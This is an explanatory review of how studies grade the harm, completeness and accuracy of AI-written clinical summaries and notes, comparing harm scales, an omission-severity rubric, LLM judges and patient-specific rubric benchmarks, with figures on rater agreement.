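Folding the harm grade into a quality score can also hide it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe how 31 physicians at UC Davis tried out an AI scribe and assessed 356 of its draft notes. The physicians checked for four kinds of error and graded the severity of each from 0 to 5. Each kind was worth one point, less 0.2 for each grade of severity, so a note with one error of the worst severity would still score 3 out of 4. The median score was a perfect 4.0, yet 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error with a severity of 4 or 5.

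A sensible report would give the number of errors, the share of summaries whose worst error scored 4 or more, and a description of each of those errors. For GPT-4 at UCSF, that share was apparently 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%. The interval is wide, but it is less misleading than a mean of 0.57, and a hospital can use the descriptions to learn which errors to look for.

### Guessing what a reader will miss

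One objection to all these scales is that an error in a summary doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The missing code stroke matters only if the next doctor relies on the summary without opening the full record or asking the patient, and then makes a different decision. A grader who assigns a 4 is guessing whether each of these things will happen, and doctors may guess differently. Williams and colleagues acknowledge in their discharge study that clinicians vary in how they interpret the grades.

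Studies usually handle this by having every grader assume that nobody corrects the error. Tortus's labellers judged what would happen if the error was "left uncorrected", the UC Davis physicians did the same, and the New York raters assumed that nobody would edit the note. Graders then judge only what follows if the reader believes the text, and don't have to guess how alert the reader is. Each error's grade is therefore a worst case, which overstates the harm expected in practice but does so in the same way for every model.

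The assumption is also plausible. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the assessed ones, about 0.8% of all notes would have entered the record with a serious error, or around 60 of the 7,545 notes in the two-month pilot. The true figure is probably lower, since many unedited notes presumably needed no editing, and a physician who spotted a serious error would fix it. Hospitals can also measure how often physicians use the drafts. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians used AI-written text in 57% of 384 discharges.

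A harder problem is that the assumption is more realistic for some errors than for others. A doctor may well notice an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, one of the serious errors at UC Davis, because it looks odd, but nothing on the page would reveal a missing code stroke. Some wrong statements are equally hard to spot. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record had "moderate", which would look normal to someone who hadn't read the record. Two errors with the same grade can therefore carry quite different risks, and the scales probably understate omissions relative to conspicuous mistakes. Omissions already made up two of the three worst errors in the UCSF emergency study and five of the LLM's six worst in the discharge study.

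### Grading the invented summary

Different schemes treat the two errors in the invented patient's summary, the wrong tumour size and the missing fall in heart function (LVEF), as follows:

| Scheme | Tumour size | Missing LVEF |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Inaccuracy, grade 0 | Omission, about grade 4 |
| Tortus | Minor hallucination | Major omission |
| UC Davis | Severity 0 | Omission, severity 4 or 5 |

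The UCSF grade for the missing LVEF is debatable. A 4 seems fairer than a 3, which is for temporary harm. Heart function often recovers after a patient stops trastuzumab, but her doctor wouldn't know her LVEF had fallen and would continue the infusions, so lasting damage is a realistic result. A literal reader could choose 7, because heart failure can be fatal and the scale doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be.

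The mean harm for the two errors is 2. If the summary also contained six trivial mistakes, the mean would drop to 0.5, although the patient would be in the same danger. The UC Davis formula would give the original summary at least 3 out of 4.

Tortus's labellers would count errors differently, because they work sentence by sentence. If the record gave the two LVEF readings in separate sentences, they would record two omissions where the UCSF residents would probably record one. The consequence would rank as "major" if the damage was permanent. To rate the likelihood, the team would need to know how often the model leaves out facts of this kind across many summaries. If it did so in one of every 25, the likelihood would be "low".

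The recommendation to continue trastuzumab doesn't fit the error types, just as it didn't fit PDSQI-9. The grader can still score it on the harm scale by considering what would happen if the doctor followed the advice, and it would also get at least a 4. The UC Davis physicians gave their highest severity score, 5, to a similar mistake, a note that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

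## Grading how much a missing fact matters: a 2026 study of AI-written consultation notes

A doctor can grade the harm from an omission only after somebody has noticed it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact from each note and tested how often LLM judges noticed a missing fact. They also wrote a rubric for grading how much each missing fact matters. Each note describes a single consultation, like the notes AI scribes write, so raters check it against a transcript instead of the patient's file.

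The team did the work in August 2026 at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. Fox is its chief executive, according to McKay's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. The study concludes that ordinary LLM judges miss omissions and that better-designed ones find them, and Composo would benefit if hospitals agreed. The team discloses this interest and has released its prompts and judgements. It also reports that the judge in Composo's own product did about as badly on omissions as the others. But Fox designed the study, ran the experiments, wrote the paper and was the physician who checked the results.

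### Reference notes with errors of their own

The team used two public collections, one of mock consultations between UK clinicians and actors and one of simulated US visits. Each consultation comes with a clinician's note, which researchers usually treat as the correct answer. A language model compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning an error or gap that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The UK notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the US notes 7.1. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes also turned a doctor's guess into a firm diagnosis.

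The 100% figure probably makes the notes look worse than they are, because a single model applied a strict standard and the UK notes are terse by design. Fox checked the repairs to only eight notes, but agreed each time that the model had found a real defect. Even if half of the discrepancies were pedantic, a typical note would still have several real ones.

A study that scores an LLM's text against a doctor's can therefore miss a fact that both left out, unless its raters also have the patient's record, as CliCARE's oncologists did.

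### Five hundred pairs

Fox and colleagues therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each one without seeing any note, and other models audited the list. On consultations the team had written itself, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. The team then repaired the reference notes and made altered copies, each with one planted error and each paired with its repaired original.

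Of the 500 pairs, 298 have an omission, such as an unmentioned allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The other 202 have an added or altered statement. The main tests used 495 pairs, including 293 omissions. Under the severity rubric, 151 of these omissions were critical, 103 supporting and 39 peripheral.

Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The team also built pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remains elsewhere in the note.

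### The severity rubric

The grader considers how much an error would matter to the patient or to the next clinician who reads the note. The rubric warns against grading "the drama of the topic", since a dull fact such as a drug allergy can be critical and a vivid symptom can be trivial. In paraphrase, the grades and their main worked anchors are:

| Grade | Definition | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The error could plausibly change what clinicians do, delay or misdirect care, or create a safety risk | A missing working diagnosis, or a tentative one written as certain; a missing or wrong allergy, interaction or contraindication; a wrong drug, dose, frequency or duration; missing advice on when to come back urgently; a missing negative finding that justifies the plan; an invented examination or result; a wrong name, sex or age |
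| Supporting | The note is less complete, clear or defensible, but the error is unlikely to change what happens next | When a symptom began, if the plan doesn't depend on it; living alone, if no immediate action follows from it; a secondary symptom that doesn't affect the diagnosis; lost nuance |
| Peripheral | No plausible clinical consequence | Small talk; closing remarks; a repeat of something the note already records |

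The grader then applies four steps in order:

1. Action test: if a competent family doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. Safety test: if the error removes a safety net or creates a latent risk, it is critical even though nothing changes today.
3. Record-quality test: if the error materially weakens the note as a clinical record, it is supporting.
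4. Any other error is peripheral.

A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one.

For the invented patient, the fall in heart function (LVEF) that the note left out is critical at step 1, because it should stop her next infusion. The grader doesn't have to estimate how likely permanent heart damage is, the estimate that made the UCSF harm grade debatable. A grader could call the harmless error in her tumour size supporting or peripheral, and under the tie-break it would be graded peripheral.

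The rubric also ranks possible omissions from her note more sensibly than PDSQI-9, which scores leaving out her blood pressure tablets and thyroid disease as worse than leaving out the LVEF. Her thyroid disease would probably count as supporting. The tablets are less clear, since a doctor unaware of them might prescribe something that interacts with them, which would make the omission critical at step 2. But neither omission could rank above leaving out the LVEF.

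The rubric's top grade is as broad as Tortus's "major" errors, so a hospital would still need a harm scale to pick out the most dangerous omissions. The rubric also raises grades. One model family graded 64% of 472 items critical with it and 51% without it.

### How well graders agreed

Before writing the rubric, the team had two language models grade the same details for importance. They barely agreed beyond chance. With the rubric, two graders did much better:

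| | Without the rubric | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Two generations of one model family | Two models from different families |
| Items | 171 | 683 |
| Raw agreement | 66% | 87% |
| Chance agreement (calculated) | About 59% | About 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.177 | 0.662 |

Chance agreement is almost the same in both columns, so the higher kappa means the graders agreed more often. The rubric may not explain all of the increase, because the graders and the items changed too. The 171 items were also harder to compare, since they came from separate lists that the team had matched by meaning. When the team used the rubric with that harder design, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56, which is probably a fairer estimate of how well graders agree when they use the rubric.

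Another check, within one model family, gave 0.39. It compared grades given using the rubric with grades an earlier generation gave without it, so it shows how much the rubric changed the grades but gives little evidence of whether two graders who both use it will agree.

Clinicians then tried the rubric on real scribe errors from a companion study. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found 618 verified failures in the 565 notes. A physician author graded 20 of the failures and matched the existing grade on 16. An independent clinician, Hannah Warren-Miell, graded 12 others and matched on 9. Together they matched on 25 of 32 (78%, 95% confidence interval roughly 61% to 89%) and were never more than one grade away.

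That last result is weaker than it sounds, because a scale with three grades leaves little room for larger gaps. An appendix describes the grades in the companion study as having only two values, and if that is right, a larger gap may have been impossible. When the clinicians' grades didn't match the existing ones, the author's were always more severe (four cases) and Warren-Miell's were always less severe (three cases). They graded different failures, so nobody knows how often they would agree with each other.

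Fox's own grades for the main study were less consistent with the models'. He matched the models' grade on 14 of 20 facts from the benchmark. He later graded 24 facts that a model had graded as part of an omission detector, and matched on only 9. The model had graded 15 of the 24 as critical, and he agreed on 3 of those. One fact that the model graded critical and he graded peripheral was that a patient had been coughing for two days. The cough seems minor on its own, but together with the signs in the patient's calf it suggests a blood clot in the lungs. After seeing the model's reasoning, he changed this grade and four others to critical, which raised the matches to 14 of 24.

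He had graded all 24 facts in under eight minutes, with a full transcript for each. Some of the changes may only show that the model was persuasive. But the cough suggests that a rater can't grade severity from the missing fact alone, and that a hospital should allow time for reading the case.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an LLM judge, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so a judge that guessed would get 0.50.

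The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best design did slightly better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57), but it was close to guessing when the missing fact was restated elsewhere (0.53).

In practice, a judge has no complete version of the note to compare against. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling a judge to check completeness mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. One design flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones.

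This is probably because a judge can compare an invented statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to compare. But doctors may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors. So the evidence that completeness is the hardest dimension to score is about LLM judges.

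The weakness also comes partly from the model and its settings. The judges could not reason before answering, and letting one of them reason at length raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.68 with the same prompt and only minimal reasoning, and it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission, compared with 2.1% of complete ones. A newer model might do better. But the gap between omissions and other errors remained in both tests, and was large enough that a hospital should ask for separate figures for omissions and other errors.

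### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the judge had a list of facts to look for. *MED-OMIT*, an earlier metric, had used this idea for summaries of a patient's history, weighting each omitted fact by its importance to a simulated diagnosis. Fox and colleagues tested two versions.

In the step-by-step method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes unsupported facts and duplicates, which leaves about 38 facts, and grades those with the severity rubric. A judge then decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent from the note, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

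The single-prompt method tells the judge to list the facts, check them and score the note from 0 to 10. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote the prompt, which worked only when the judge had room to reason. The method flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

| | Step by step | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
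| Complete notes that it flagged (false alarms) | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes that restated the fact elsewhere | 0 of 57 flagged | 4 of 57 flagged |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A low score |

At these rates, if a hospital checked 1,000 notes and 100 of them lacked an important fact, the step-by-step method would flag about 25 of the 100 and 24 complete notes. The single prompt would flag about 37 of the 100 and 56 complete notes. Both would miss most omissions, so neither could replace a doctor's review. A named fact is much quicker to check than a low score, so it may be worth the extra cost.

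The rates changed when the team ran both methods on real scribe notes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the companion study had found no errors. The step-by-step method flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, and the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions, because a note with no verified error can still be incomplete. When the team reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes it knows to be complete.

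The step-by-step method starts by listing facts from the transcript, as the team did when building the test, so it might succeed because of this resemblance. Two results weaken that concern. A cruder method with different prompts separated the pairs about as well, and the step-by-step method appeared to identify the right fact in 34 of the 45 flagged real notes with a verified omission. Fox also sided with the step-by-step method on all ten notes he reviewed where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, although he had designed the method. The main gap is that no outside doctors have confirmed that they would expect a good note to include the removed facts.

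### What a completeness anchor should ask for

To get CliCARE's top score for completeness, a text must cover every critical aspect, so the rater has to work out what those aspects are while reading. The results suggest giving the rater a list of the patient's key facts, already graded by importance, and asking whether the text includes each one. For the invented patient, the list would include her diagnosis, operation, drug and fall in LVEF, so the rater would notice that the LVEF was missing.

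The rater should give a verdict on each fact before giving a score. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked for a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 0.79.

The score also shouldn't be the share of facts present. If the list for the invented patient had 38 facts, a summary that lacked only the LVEF would be 97% complete. In the study, complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so a threshold could hardly separate them. On one set of notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate. The anchors could therefore define a 1 as a summary that lacks any critical fact and a 3 as one that lacks only supporting facts.

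Even the 3 may be too harsh, since good notes often leave out supporting facts. When the team flagged notes for missing these facts as well, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes. A long list of required facts could also penalize a summary that a doctor would find concise. The models listed about 42 per consultation, where human authors had listed 24, so the team kept only the facts whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient.

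The anchor also has to define what counts as missing. When Fox and colleagues had one model check the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Differences of that size could explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in their study but 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Raters need a rule in advance for facts that appear under the wrong heading or only in passing. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether a fact list helps doctors agree on completeness, so a hospital that adopts one should measure that before relying on the scores.

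## NPC-RubricBench: patient-specific criteria in place of a five-point scale

Some researchers now replace the single rating on an anchored scale with many small requirements, called atomic criteria, which they write separately for each patient. For the invented breast cancer patient, "How complete is this summary, from 1 to 5?" becomes a series of questions such as "Does it report that her LVEF fell from 62% to 48%?" Atomic criteria work much like the fact lists that help judges find omissions, but they also cover decisions and safety.

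HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, popularized the approach. Physicians wrote criteria for its health conversations, and an LLM judge checks a chatbot's reply against them one by one. Several medical benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases for comparing models) have since adapted the idea, including NPC-RubricBench, which dates from October 2026 and covers cancer care from the first symptoms to follow-up.

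### One patient, six decisions

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma at two hospitals in Guangzhou, China. Doctors treat this cancer of the upper throat, behind the nose, mainly with radiotherapy. The study divides the patients' care into six phases: work-up (choosing tests), diagnosis, staging (how far the cancer has spread), treatment, toxicity (side effects) and follow-up. Each patient contributed at most one decision point per phase, for a total of 941, and 30 LLMs answered a question at each one.

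At each phase of care, the LLMs received only the information the hospital had at the time. A model choosing tests during the work-up did not have the later biopsy result, and the criteria for that phase came from the same limited evidence. This protects the scores from hindsight. A doctor grading from the complete file might mark down a reasonable plan because the cancer later came back, or expect a response to mention a scan that nobody had yet done.

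### From template to criterion

Three radiation oncologists agreed on the requirements for each phase and wrote them as templates with blanks. One template for the work-up requires a response to identify the patient's main symptoms. For one patient, the completed criterion requires the response to report a lump on the left side of the neck that had been there for 20 days. Other templates apply only if the record contains a particular fact. The same patient's notes document cirrhosis, so the criteria for the treatment phase include recognising that cirrhosis makes chemotherapy riskier.

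An LLM helped to fill in the blanks, and the specialists reviewed the results. This produced 17,688 criteria, about 19 per decision point, which three doctors could hardly have written from scratch. But if the LLM overlooks a fact in the record, there is no criterion for it, and a response that omits the fact loses no points. A specialist reviewing the list will notice a badly worded criterion more easily than a missing one.

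The criteria fall under five dimensions. The first three examples below come from the patient with the neck lump, and the last two are general requirements that the team adapted to each case:

| Dimension | Example | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | States that the biopsy shows differentiated non-keratinising carcinoma | Met, partial, omission, error |
| Evidence grounding | Reports a lump on the left side of the neck for 20 days | Met, partial, omission, error |
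| Status determination | Recognises that nothing definitely shows a recurrence, but that recent scans are too incomplete to rule one out | Met, partial, omission, error |
| Evidence faithfulness | Adds no test results that are missing from the record | Met, not met |
| Safety adherence | Doesn't treat an uncertain finding as definite spread | Met, not met |

"Partial" means correct but incomplete, and only some criteria allow it. An omission leaves the required content out, while an error contradicts the evidence or the criterion. A met criterion counts 1, a partial one 0.5, an omission or "not met" 0, and an error -0.5. With n criteria in a dimension, the score is

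score = (100 / n) × sum of the verdict values

and any negative total becomes 0. One follow-up response met one of its seven decision criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100 / 7) × 2.5, or 35.7.

NPC-RubricBench's evidence faithfulness dimension corresponds to factual accuracy in CliCARE's rubric, and its evidence grounding dimension corresponds to completeness. Decision quality and safety adherence together cover clinical soundness. NPC-RubricBench has no separate dimension for actionability, although many of its decision criteria require something specific, such as a named test or an interval between scans.

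Status determination has no clear equivalent among CliCARE's four dimensions. It covers whether the model understands the patient's current state and whether the evidence is strong enough for a decision. A confident conclusion that happened to be right would probably pass under a soundness anchor even if the tests needed to support it were missing.

### Criteria for the invented patient

The same approach can be sketched for the invented patient, using the drug label's rules and treating her summary and recommendation as one response:

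| Dimension | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | Reports that LVEF fell from 62% before treatment to 48% | Omission |
| Evidence grounding | Reports that the tumour measured 2.4 cm | Error |
| Status determination | Recognises that the fall is large enough to withhold trastuzumab | Omission |
| Decision quality | Advises withholding the next dose | Error |
| Decision quality | Advises repeating the LVEF measurement in four weeks | Omission, perhaps partial |
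| Evidence faithfulness | Gives no measurement that conflicts with the record | Not met |
| Safety adherence | Doesn't advise more trastuzumab while LVEF is this low | Not met |

One PDSQI-9 rater could count the missing LVEF readings as one omission and another could count them as two, which changed the score. In NPC-RubricBench, whoever writes the list of criteria decides this before anyone starts rating. The list also shows a developer what went wrong, which a completeness score of 1 doesn't.

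One remaining problem is that the wrong tumour size and the advice to continue the drug each count against two dimensions. The equal weights are a more serious problem. Suppose the list for evidence grounding also included her diagnosis, operation and drug, making five criteria. A summary that met all of them except the LVEF criterion, a dangerous omission, would score 80. A summary that reported the LVEF but made the harmless mistake of getting the tumour size wrong would score 70, because an error loses more points than an omission.

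The bad recommendation would still lower the decision and safety scores, but a summary on its own contains no decision to score. Whoever writes a rubric for summaries would need to give the LVEF more weight or require it for a pass.

### Errors in staging, omissions in the work-up

Zhang and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all 30 models. For decision quality, the shares of criteria with each kind of failure were:

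| Phase | Decision points | Omissions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 191 | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 179 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 130 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 177 | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Toxicity | 103 | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 161 | 30.4% | 1.0% |

During the work-up, models often proposed a biopsy and scans but omitted hepatitis B screening or baseline hearing and dental checks. In staging, they nearly always gave an answer, but misread how far the tumour had invaded, mistook unremarkable lymph nodes for cancer or applied the wrong rules. A rater checking only whether the statements were correct would have found almost nothing wrong with the work-ups. Both kinds of failure might have scored 2 on a five-point scale, although a reminder of what to include would help with the omissions and do little for the staging errors.

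The phases differ partly because of how the criteria are worded. A model can hardly get "recommend a hearing test" wrong except by leaving it out, but a model asked for the cancer's stage has to give a specific answer, which could be wrong.

The staging criteria also depend on one another. Each case has four decision criteria, evidently one each for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N), distant spread (M) and the overall stage, which follows from the other three. A misread tumour can therefore make the overall stage wrong too, and two errors out of four cut the score from 100 to 25. The best average for staging was 56.0, compared with 94.7 for diagnosis. Staging is clearly harder for the models, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. A rubric writer could avoid the double penalty by checking only whether the overall stage follows from the categories the model gave.

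These percentages don't estimate how often a model would fail in a hospital, because the team deliberately added less common situations to the test.

### A safety score of 90

Qwen3.8-27B averaged 90.3 out of 100 for safety adherence in the diagnosis phase, yet it broke at least one safety criterion in 68 of the 179 cases (38.0%). The average is still high because a diagnosis case has about four safety criteria, so breaking one lowers that case's score by roughly 23 points. If 62% of cases score 100 and the rest break slightly more than one criterion on average, the overall average is about 90.

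GPT-5.1 shows the same pattern between dimensions. It had the highest decision-quality score in the work-up phase (96.7) but broke at least one safety criterion in 36.6% of those cases. The safety criteria for that phase cover premature conclusions and unjustified tests.

The violation rate, the share of cases with at least one broken criterion, is the more useful figure for a hospital, because breaking one safety rule can harm a patient even if the model follows the rest. But it rises with the length of the list. Staging has seven safety criteria per case and follow-up has about two and a half. If a model had a 5% chance of breaking each one, its violation rate would be 30% in staging and 12% in follow-up. The median rates for the 30 models were 87.7% and 16.1%, and list length explains some of that gap but not all of it. Violation rates are therefore much more comparable between models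 that face the same list than between phases or benchmarks.

The rate also ignores how serious each violation is, so a doctor would still have to grade the harm.

### Prompts that resemble the rubric

The team tested the models on each case with three prompts. The standard prompt named the task, such as determining the patient's stage. A broad prompt asked only for the patient's current situation and the next step. A detailed prompt listed what to cover, such as the T, N and M categories with the evidence for each.

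The broad prompt lowered average decision quality in all 30 models, typically by 10.5 points. The answers weren't necessarily wrong, since a sensible reply to a general question may leave out items on a list written for a specific one. The detailed prompt raised decision quality in 28 models, typically by 2.2 points, but lowered faithfulness in 28 models and safety in 19.

A likely explanation is that a model fills every heading it is given, even when the record does not support an entry. In one toxicity case, the detailed prompt led a model to add a useful grade for the patient's mouth inflammation. But the model also reported unconfirmed inflammation of the oesophagus and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether it was still under way.

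Reporting the five dimensions separately exposed the trade-off. A team that scored only decision quality would have adopted the detailed prompt, and a team that averaged them all might have seen no change. The finding also matters for hospitals that have an LLM fill in forms, which should accept "not documented" as an entry.

### How to write a criterion

PanCanBench, from March 2026, has the clearest published rules for writing criteria. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, wrote 3,130 criteria for 282 real questions that patients and relatives had sent to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, a US charity. Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) drafted the criteria for each question separately, an LLM merged the two lists, and a third fellow made the final selection. Their rules were, in short:

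- Write each criterion for one particular question, as a full sentence that makes sense on its own.
- Award all of the points or none.
- Give up to 10 points according to importance, and deduct up to 10 for misleading content.
- Word it so that an undergraduate preparing for medical school could apply it.

The team tested the draft criteria by having two LLMs grade the same responses. When their totals differed by more than 20 points out of 100, a third LLM reworded the criteria. One draft criterion stated only that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to help in any cancer. One LLM gave a response 0 out of 10 because it never mentioned the lack of evidence, while the other gave it 10 because it didn't recommend vitamin C. The reworded criterion requires the response to state explicitly that the treatment is unproven.

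Weighting criteria by importance solves the problem of equal weights only if the weights are sensible. In a sample list for the vitamin C question, advising the patient to consult an oncologist earns 10 points and mentioning possible toxicities earns 1. A reply that said only that the treatment lacks FDA approval, that guidelines don't recommend it and that the patient should ask an oncologist would get 25 of the 44 points, or 57%. The weakest of the 22 models tested averaged 46.5%.

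General advice of this kind is easy to produce. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the clinical content of the case. Every model had this gap. A list padded with general criteria will therefore make models look better than they are, which is a good reason to write criteria for the individual patient.

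### Do small criteria make doctors agree?

A yes-or-no question about one fact seems easier to agree on than a score for a whole page. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on metabolic health in which such questions sped up grading and improved agreement. In their own test, two junior doctors and a specialist with over 20 years' experience graded 108 responses without knowing which model had written them. Pairs of doctors gave the same verdict 84.0% of the time, and the LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the doctors 80.1% of the time.

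| Dimension | Possible verdicts | Doctors with each other | Doctors with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Up to 4 | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Evidence grounding | Up to 4 | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| Status determination | Up to 4 | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Evidence faithfulness | 2 | 99.0% | 84.8% |
| Safety adherence | 2 | 95.7% | 91.2% |

Agreement was lowest on status determination, where the doctors had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. This is plausible because that decision takes more judgement than finding a fact. But the figures are raw percentages, and chance agreement inflates them most in the last two rows, where raters have only two options and most responses meet most of the criteria.

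The size of the effect depends on how often each verdict occurred in the sample, which the paper doesn't report, but it can be roughly estimated. If the doctors and the judge each marked 90% of the faithfulness criteria as met, they would agree by chance 82% of the time, and the observed agreement of 84.8% would give a kappa of only 0.16. For status determination, the average scores of the 30 models imply a mix of roughly 50% met, 25% partial, 15% omissions and 10% errors. If both the doctors and the judge gave verdicts in those proportions, chance agreement would be 34.5%, and the observed 69.3% would give a kappa of 0.53. The judge may therefore be fairly dependable on status determination, which had the lowest raw agreement, but not on faithfulness.

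The faithfulness row is worrying even without this calculation. The doctors were almost unanimous, yet the judge disagreed with them on about one criterion in seven. It may have detected invented facts that they missed, or it may have marked harmless wording as a violation. The published faithfulness results for all 30 models depend on which is true. A follow-up case has seven faithfulness criteria on average, so a judge that wrongly failed one criterion in ten would report at least one violation in 52% of faithful responses. The median violation rate in follow-up was 50.6%. The comparison between prompts is safer because the same judge marked all three versions, although a longer response contains more text that it could mark as a violation.

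Larger studies of physicians also give little support to the idea that small criteria are more reliable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that recur across HealthBench's conversations. In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and one mostly senior, each made the same 82,500 yes-or-no decisions. In PanCanBench, two oncology fellows marked 424 criteria.

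| Study | Raters' task | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Yes or no | 78% | About 0.38 |
| PanCanBench | Yes or no | Not reported | 0.52 |
| ClinConsensus | Yes or no | About 77% | About 0.54 |
| PDSQI-9 | Anchored scales from 1 to 5 | Not reported | 0.58 |

The HealthBench and ClinConsensus figures in the last column are estimates. HealthBench physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met, so random pairs of verdicts would differ 35% of the time. Real pairs differed 22% of the time. ClinConsensus reported agreement as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across the models, with a mean of 0.772. Both groups marked slightly more than half of the criteria as met, so macro-F1 should be close to raw agreement and chance agreement is about 50%.

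The table shows that raters still disagree a good deal when a judgement is turned into yes-or-no questions, even in PanCanBench, where the writers aimed for wording that an undergraduate could apply. It doesn't prove that a five-point scale is better, because the PDSQI-9 figure is Krippendorff's alpha for single raters and is raised by the deliberately bad summaries in that study.

A total score built from 20 or 30 verdicts could be more reliable than any one of them, but none of these figures measure that. Adding up verdicts wouldn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict. GPT-5.1, the main judge in ClinConsensus, marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. ClinConsensus trained a small Qwen model on physicians' verdicts, and it matched the physicians better than GPT-5.1 did, with an average macro-F1 of 0.826 against 0.759.

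### Why doctors still disagree

In the HealthBench data, few of the obvious explanations account for much of the disagreement between physicians. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion being applied accounted for 15.8% of that variation, but for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case. That share overstates the disagreement because it also includes real differences between good and bad responses.

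Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that raters should have the full record, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

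The ClinConsensus physicians had particular trouble with responses that seemed reasonable but left something implied, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. For the invented patient, "monitor her heart closely" might or might not satisfy a criterion about repeating the LVEF measurement. PanCanBench settles such cases in advance by requiring the response to state the point explicitly, but this also penalises responses that any competent oncologist would have understood.

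### What a full list can miss

Because a list of criteria covers only what its writers thought of, Zhao and colleagues also checked the facts separately. They split each response into single claims and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search, judge each one. A claim counted as false only if both models rejected it. The share of responses with at least one false claim ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

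OpenAI's o3 had the best rubric score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the company's GPT models. All of these models are now old, but newer ones could show the same mismatch, because a response can include every required point and add a false one that no criterion mentions. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, which is true only of stage IV. A patient who believed that might give up on treatment that could still cure them. A criterion could forbid this mistake, but nobody can list every mistake in advance. PDSQI-9's accuracy scale avoids this problem because raters must trace every statement back to the notes.

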